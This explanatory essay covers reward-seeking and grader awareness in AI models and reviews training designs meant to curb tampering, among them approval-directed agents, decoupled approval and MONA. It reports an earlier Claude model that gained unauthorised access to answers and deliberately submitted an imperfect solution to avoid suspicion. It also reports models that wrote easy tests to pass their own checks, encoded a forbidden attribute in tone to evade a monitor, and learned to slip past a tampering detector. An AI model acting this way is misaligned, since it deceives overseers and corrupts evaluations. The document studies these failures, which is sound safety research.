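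Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. They applied it at 50 random points in each transcript from coding tasks used in training, and another Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. In some kinds of task the descriptions often showed this awareness, although the model seldom mentioned a grader in its written reasoning. Usually the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. In some transcripts it seemed to consider how its actions would look to the grader, but almost only in tasks where Anthropic saw a high risk of models exploiting an AI grader. Awareness also increased during training in those tasks.

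The tool can produce false descriptions, so the researchers compared its results with a simpler measure of internal activity, which broadly agreed. To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, they suppressed the corresponding internal activity while the model worked. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, but the content of its solutions seemed to change little.

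These habits make a good impression without improving the program, so they are closer to seeking approval than editing a test is. But the judge was another AI model, and the awareness was low in records of real use within Anthropic. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly, so something besides awareness must also affect them. Anthropic did not think the results were cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it recommended monitoring.

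A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it, just as an employee can know that a manager will review a report and still write it for the reader. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its card for Astra, using "metagaming" for any written reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding that an internal monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. That finding is therefore only indirect evidence of reward-seeking.

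Another of their examples is more suggestive. An earlier Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score would have had no reason to do this unless it expected an observer to take the score away. The Claude model was reasoning about what an observer would think, though perhaps only to keep a good score.

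### A scoring process or a person's mind

A rewarded habit could explain why a model targeted users who liked red, so the document experiments are better evidence of a learned objective. The o3 checkpoints had never been rewarded for following the invented preferences, which they learned about only after reinforcement learning. A habit tied to particular words or users can't explain why a model would switch to single quotation marks after learning that a grader likes them. The model must have at least a general tendency to do what it believes the grader rewards.

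The grader in the documents, however, was an automated process that scores code, so a model can satisfy it without affecting what anyone thinks. Among the possible targets for an assistant, satisfying this grader counts as aiming at the score. The late checkpoint more often did what the grader would reward than what users or OpenAI's leadership would prefer. For coding tasks, the results are therefore evidence against an objective of pleasing people and are closer to Cohen's prediction that advanced agents will pursue the signal itself.

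Reward models are a step closer to people because they learn from human ratings, though a reward model's preference is still a score. Højmark and colleagues mention a closely related experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who used documents of the same kind to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer. The models then behaved in line with those beliefs.

There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to chatbots. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. Their experiments provide little evidence about how the same model would answer someone who asked why bread dough has to rest. The o3 checkpoints also predate safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3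 that OpenAI released. Two released models, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had gaps of 33 and 2 points, which suggests that the tendency varies a lot.

The method also cannot show why a model seeks its grader's approval. A model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from modifying it. Both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader is watching, and the researchers' definition deliberately includes both. The difference matters for whether an objective is task-scoped, because a model that seeks approval to avoid modification already has an objective that extends beyond its current task. It also has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect it.

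### What a test of human approval would need

To test whether a model aims at human approval, the documents would have to describe a conflict between what people approve of and what is useful to them. Replacing the automated grader with a person would not be enough, because following users' preferences counts as correct behavior in the existing experiments. If users prefer double quotation marks, a model that aims to help them and one that aims for their approval will both use double quotation marks.

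Suppose an assistant can begin an explanation either with an example or with the general principle. One copy learns that users like explanations that begin with an example but understand more from those that begin with the principle. The other copy learns the reverse. If f is beginning with an example, A is what users approve of and O is what produces the outcome they want, the measure would be

approval gap = rate_f(A_f, O_¬f) − rate_f(A_¬f, O_f)

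A positive gap would mean that users' approval influenced the model more than their understanding did. It still would not show that the model's target was a state of mind, because approval normally leads to a good rating and a high score. Other comparisons would have to separate these:

| Comparison | Conflict described in the documents |
|---|---|
| Approval and recorded rating | Raters like answers that begin with an example, but their guidelines require them to mark such answers down |
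| Recorded rating and reward model's score | Raters give these answers high marks, but the reward model learned from older ratings and scores them low |
| Satisfaction now and later | Users enjoy these answers at first but are less satisfied with them a week later |

In each case, a second copy would learn the opposite. With n possible targets and k features, comparing every pair in both directions takes k × n × (n − 1) copies. The researchers trained 36 copies for each o3 checkpoint, to compare four targets using three features. Comparing the seven things that "human approval" can refer to would take 126 copies with the same number of features.

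The test should use conversations and compare checkpoints from before and after training on human feedback, to measure the effect of that training. The researchers would also need a user-pleasing model that reliably passes the initial check. They would have to make sure that models recall what people like as readily as what automated graders reward, because otherwise a small approval gap might only reflect poor recall.

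A large approval gap would suggest that the model aims at approval, but not whether that aim is limited to the task, because in all these comparisons the model can only choose how to write its answer. To test the objective's scope, researchers could give the assistant a way to contact the user after the task. One copy of the assistant would learn that a friendly follow-up message makes people think better of the earlier answer, and another would learn that it makes no difference. If the first copy sent many more messages that users had not asked for and did not need, its objective would probably extend beyond the task.

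## Training designs that keep approval within the task

Sending friendly messages after finishing a task can earn an assistant more reward only if its reward depends on what people think later. Developers decide what the reward depends on. Several researchers have proposed designs that still rely on human judgement but give a system less to gain from influencing the people who judge it.

### Taking approved actions and causing approval

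In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Before acting, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Its objective depends on the overseer's judgement of the action, not on how the overseer feels afterwards.

Let H(a) be the rating the overseer would give action a on reflection, and let M be the rating the overseer records after the agent has acted. An approval-directed agent chooses

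the action a with the highest E[ H(a) ]

while an agent that aims to cause approval chooses

the action a with the highest E[ M | the agent takes a ]

An assistant could raise M by emailing the user's friends and asking them to praise its answer beforehand. But a user who thought about this at length would probably object, so H(a) is low and an approval-directed assistant would not send the emails. For the same reason, it would not acquire resources or avoid shutdown if the overseer would disapprove.

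The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best option a 1 and every other option a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead always gives the detour 0.995, because it takes only a little longer, the agent takes the detour.

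In an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano argued that the design tolerates errors well, since even a crude model of people predicts that they would not approve of being killed. He also reported the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a system predicting approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get that measure slightly wrong, and kill its users as a result. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of people's approval. Ryan Carey raised a harder problem in the comments. An agent searching for the highest-rated action may over-optimise its model of approval, as policies did with Gao and colleagues' reward models.

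Christiano supported the design with arguments, not experiments. The main obstacle is obtaining H(a), because developers only have records of M, the ratings people actually gave. M and H(a) are nearly the same as long as nothing has improperly influenced the raters, so a model trained on these ratings may learn to cause approval instead of taking approved actions. The training data would be consistent with either objective, as in the maze where every door was red.

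Assistants pose a further difficulty because most of their actions are pieces of text. An overseer can read a plan to bribe the user's friends and reject it before anyone comes to harm. But a misleading answer has already influenced the overseer by the time they rate it, so long reflection helps only if they can discover that the answer is wrong.

### The rater as a sensor

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats whatever produces the reward as part of the world that an agent can affect. A reward function turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with this function or feed it false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and the car stops driving.

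A human rater can fail in both ways. The rater reads a conversation, forms a belief about what happened and judges it by a standard. In the failed booking, a false confirmation works like the GPS bug, because it breaks the link between what the rater sees and whether the user has a ticket. If the assistant instead talks the user out of the trip, it changes the standard.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate false inputs with a small grid in which an agent should carry diamonds to a goal area. The reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows there. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds over all four squares the camera covers, then point the camera at the goal area for the maximum reward.

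They suggest two ways to prevent this. The reward can depend on the full history of the agent's actions, which would include sticking pictures on the lens. Or it can depend on what the agent believes, since an agent that plans well has to track where the diamonds are, whatever its camera shows. For a booking assistant, the first method means showing the rater the airline's error message as well as the chat. The second means reading from the network whether it represents the booking as failed. That may be hard, because Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance at identifying faulty programs.

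Two further remedies protect the standard that the rater applies. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the objective is about the user's preferences, and a rating is only evidence of what they are. Suppose an assistant thinks the user is equally likely to care most about reaching the wedding or about avoiding hassle. It admits that the booking failed and offers a longer route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who cares most about the wedding would give this a thumbs-up with probability 0.6, and one who cares most about avoiding hassle would do so with probability 0.2. A thumbs-up then triples the odds that the user cares most about the wedding. If the assistant had falsely confirmed the booking, both kinds of user would have given a thumbs-up with probability 0.9. That thumbs-up would leave the odds unchanged, so it would provide no evidence about the user's preferences,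 and it has no value in itself.

The designers have to supply these probabilities, because the assistant never observes people's true preferences and so cannot check the probabilities against them. If the designers assume that people give a thumbs-up only when they got what they wanted, the assistant will treat a thumbs-up after a lie as a sign that the lie served the user.

The other remedy uses the ratings that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In a second version of the grid, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent visits. The safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. For the booking assistant, a safe policy might be to write down the request and say nothing else. Under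 that policy the user would still have wanted to reach the wedding, so the assistant gets no reward for talking them out of it.

This remedy can also make an assistant ignore changes of mind it should respect. Suppose the assistant truthfully reports that the fare has tripled, and the user decides not to go. Under the safe policy, the user would never have heard about the fare and would still want the ticket, so the assistant has reason to buy it.

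Everitt and colleagues prove that, with either remedy, an agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. Even this could be harmful, and they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The proofs also need three assumptions:

- The user's feedback is private to the agent, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does next.
- The feedback contains no information about how the world works.
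- The reward does not depend directly on the feedback.

All of these assumptions are hard to meet in a conversation. When a user writes "yes, book it", the message gives feedback on a plan, but the user also remembers writing it and may feel committed to the trip. The assistant could therefore have reason to seek a yes for its effect on the user rather than as evidence of what the user wants. Messages also contain information about the world, such as the date of a wedding. The third assumption fails whenever the recorded rating is itself the reward. Ratings from a contractor who never talks to the user come closer to meeting the assumptions, although the contractor knows less about what the user wants.

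### Ignoring gains made through a protected variable

Developers may not know what a user's opinions should be and still want an assistant not to profit from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their objective counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate variable. If ā is some default action, Z is the delicate variable and U is utility, the score of an action a is

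E[ U if the agent takes a, with Z as it would have been under ā ]

In the baking example, Z is the quality the user expects, and the default is to give no warning. The calculation therefore keeps expectations at 8, whatever the assistant writes. The reply that begins by warning that most advice fails scores 5, and the reply with 200 words of advice scores 6.5, so the warning no longer gives the assistant a higher score.

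Farquhar and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still blocking it, finds that it is 0 and takes the long path. This agent gains nothing by pushing the person, but it still responds to where they are, and takes the short path if they end up in the river by accident.

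They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommenders earned reward for clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replaced the worst. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender could fairly win loyalty by providing a good service.

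Across 100 runs, tastes drifted more slowly with the path-specific objective than without it. Accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens those tastes whether or not the recommender is rewarded for it.

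Removing the incentive to influence a variable therefore makes a system safe only if that variable is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter pressure from many directions. Such stability is less plausible for a user who relies on one assistant for daily advice.

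The calculation also requires a causal model of the user. Beyond a single step, developers cannot learn from experiments alone how much of an effect passes through the protected variable, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what to protect. Protecting all of a user's beliefs would remove the reward for explaining anything to the user. Expectations about the quality of advice are easier to separate from the task, but developers must first think to protect them.

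### Rating one action and taking another

There is a simpler method for protecting the mechanism that produces ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. Over time, it might make the user easier to satisfy or more inclined to give high ratings. The paper's remedy is to draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training then adjusts the policy using only the rated action.

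Suppose a policy chooses equally often between doing its job, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent took, tampering gets 5 and the job gets 1, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the overseer rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent took, so tampering adds 5 to half of the ratings for each action. The average rating is then 3.5 for the job and 2.5 for tampering, which keeps the true difference of 1, so training favours the job.

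This works because the corruption has the same effect on every rating. Uesato and colleagues prove that such corruption cancels out of the average training update, even if the overseer does not recognise tampering.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room represented the feedback, so the agent could alter it by moving the blocks. The approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards, not from people.

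| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval that already took long-term consequences into account, so training only had to consider one step at a time. An agent trained this way tampered when it happened to pass the blocks but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With a different learning algorithm, tampering rates were higher, at 26% without decoupling and 12% with it.

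The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

For an assistant, decoupling would protect against only some kinds of influence. In the baking example, a warning that lowers a user's expectations from 8 to 4 adds 2 points to any reply they rate afterwards, whatever its quality. Decoupling cancels these points if the assistant sends the reply containing the warning and the user rates a different one. But if the user rates the reply containing the warning, they read the warning before giving a score, and only that reply gains the 2 points. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and exclude them from the proof. Flattery and false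 confirmations are both self-aggrandizing in this sense.

Raters would also have a harder job, because they would have to judge replies the assistant never sent and imagine what would have followed.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The agent that tampered only when it passed the blocks suggests that a short training horizon does much of the work. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a method around this idea, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, explain, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

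reward now + expected total of all later rewards

whereas MONA chooses it to maximise

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

The agent can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer expects each step to help. A step earns no extra reward for making later rewards easier to get, unless the overseer can see why that would be useful. In causal diagram terms, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its current situation and rewards but not on later ones.

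The researchers tested MONA on tasks where cheating took more than one step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. Easy and demanding tests can be equally correct, so MONA gave the model no reason to switch to easy ones.

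In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy but made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

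In the third task, an agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released with the original work and adds a small experiment. In the original work, MONA's approval signal was nearly perfect and was calculated from a policy that behaved as intended. Heath's experiment replaced it with approval from classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and cheating behaviour.

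| Training method | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with near-perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent mostly failed to do anything useful, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer trick, which takes two boxes. Heath attributes the failures to too little training: between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The experiment doesn't show whether cheating would return once the agent became competent.

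Whether approval keeps out hidden signals depends on how the overseer forms the forecast. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task, and used its result as the approval for the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back because the fixed copy also responded to a negative tone. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than on how it turns out.

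This advice conflicts with the best remedy for the failed booking, which was to check the airline's records. A rater who judges only by appearances will approve the false confirmation. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after an answer, such as the user being turned away at the airport. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes is riskier for very capable systems, because it rewards any method that produces a good-looking outcome, including methods no one understands. They would keep the forecasts and find other ways to help raters spot false claims.

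The MONA paper says explicitly that the method does not address sycophancy, which takes only one step. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies, as InstructGPT was, is already trained in much the way MONA recommends, and it can still learn to flatter. MONA is more useful for assistants that take dozens of steps before anyone rates them. Even then, each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. If one step covers a whole flight booking, from opening the airline's website to reporting back, a lie in the report is again a one-step problem that MONA does not address.

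### Costs in usefulness

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to its overseer. In chess, it would choose moves that its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano acknowledged on Arbital that such agents have only as much foresight as their users. He thought this was manageable because people could take days over a decision that an AI system made in seconds, and could use other AI systems to help them.

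MONA has the same limit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating, so MONA would have been unlikely to find it. The method can still produce systems that are better than people. If the forecasts of how well an expert would do after each action are accurate, an agent that always picks the action with the best forecast does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at every step, but only by choosing actions that the forecasts rate higher.

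Longer horizons recover some of the lost performance. In the camera task, an agent that looked several steps ahead could succeed even with inaccurate forecasts, but beyond some horizon it learned to block the camera. The researchers found settings that avoided both poor performance and cheating, but they were working in a small grid where they could measure cheating directly. Developers of a general assistant would have to choose a horizon without knowing what cheating would look like.

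In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because developers could still notice cheating and correct it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, although the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. For long tasks of this kind, giving up some performance to use MONA now looks more worthwhile than it did in 2025.

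### Changing the incentive and changing the learned objective

These designs change what earns reward, but none of them directly sets the objective a model learns. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the training process, not what a trained model may pursue. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a model that never gained from tampering in training might tamper in new situations. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA removes the incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that a model won't do so, because the model may have acquired the tendency elsewhere.

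One run of the loan experiment shows how much a model's existing tendencies can matter. The researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned extra reward. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone. The researchers think earlier training had already given the model a tendency to avoid mentioning nationality, so it rarely tried the option that would have earned the most reward.

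Incentives can still affect which objective a model learns by creating cases where possible targets conflict. Suppose an assistant could pursue either approval of its current step or its users' approval over the coming months, and a step that builds dependence on the assistant loses, say, 0.1 points of approval now but gains 1 point later. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole period rewards that step and so favours the longer-term target, while MONA penalises it and so favours approval of the current step. Both methods reward a flattering reply that pleases the user now and brings them back next month, so such replies don't favour either target.

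An assistant trained with MONA is therefore more likely to have a task-scoped objective if its training includes many steps that would trade present approval for later approval. The MONA experiments did not test this, because they measured how models behaved on the kinds of task they had trained on. A more direct test would train one copy of an assistant with MONA and another with ordinary reinforcement learning, then compare how many unneeded follow-up messages each sent.
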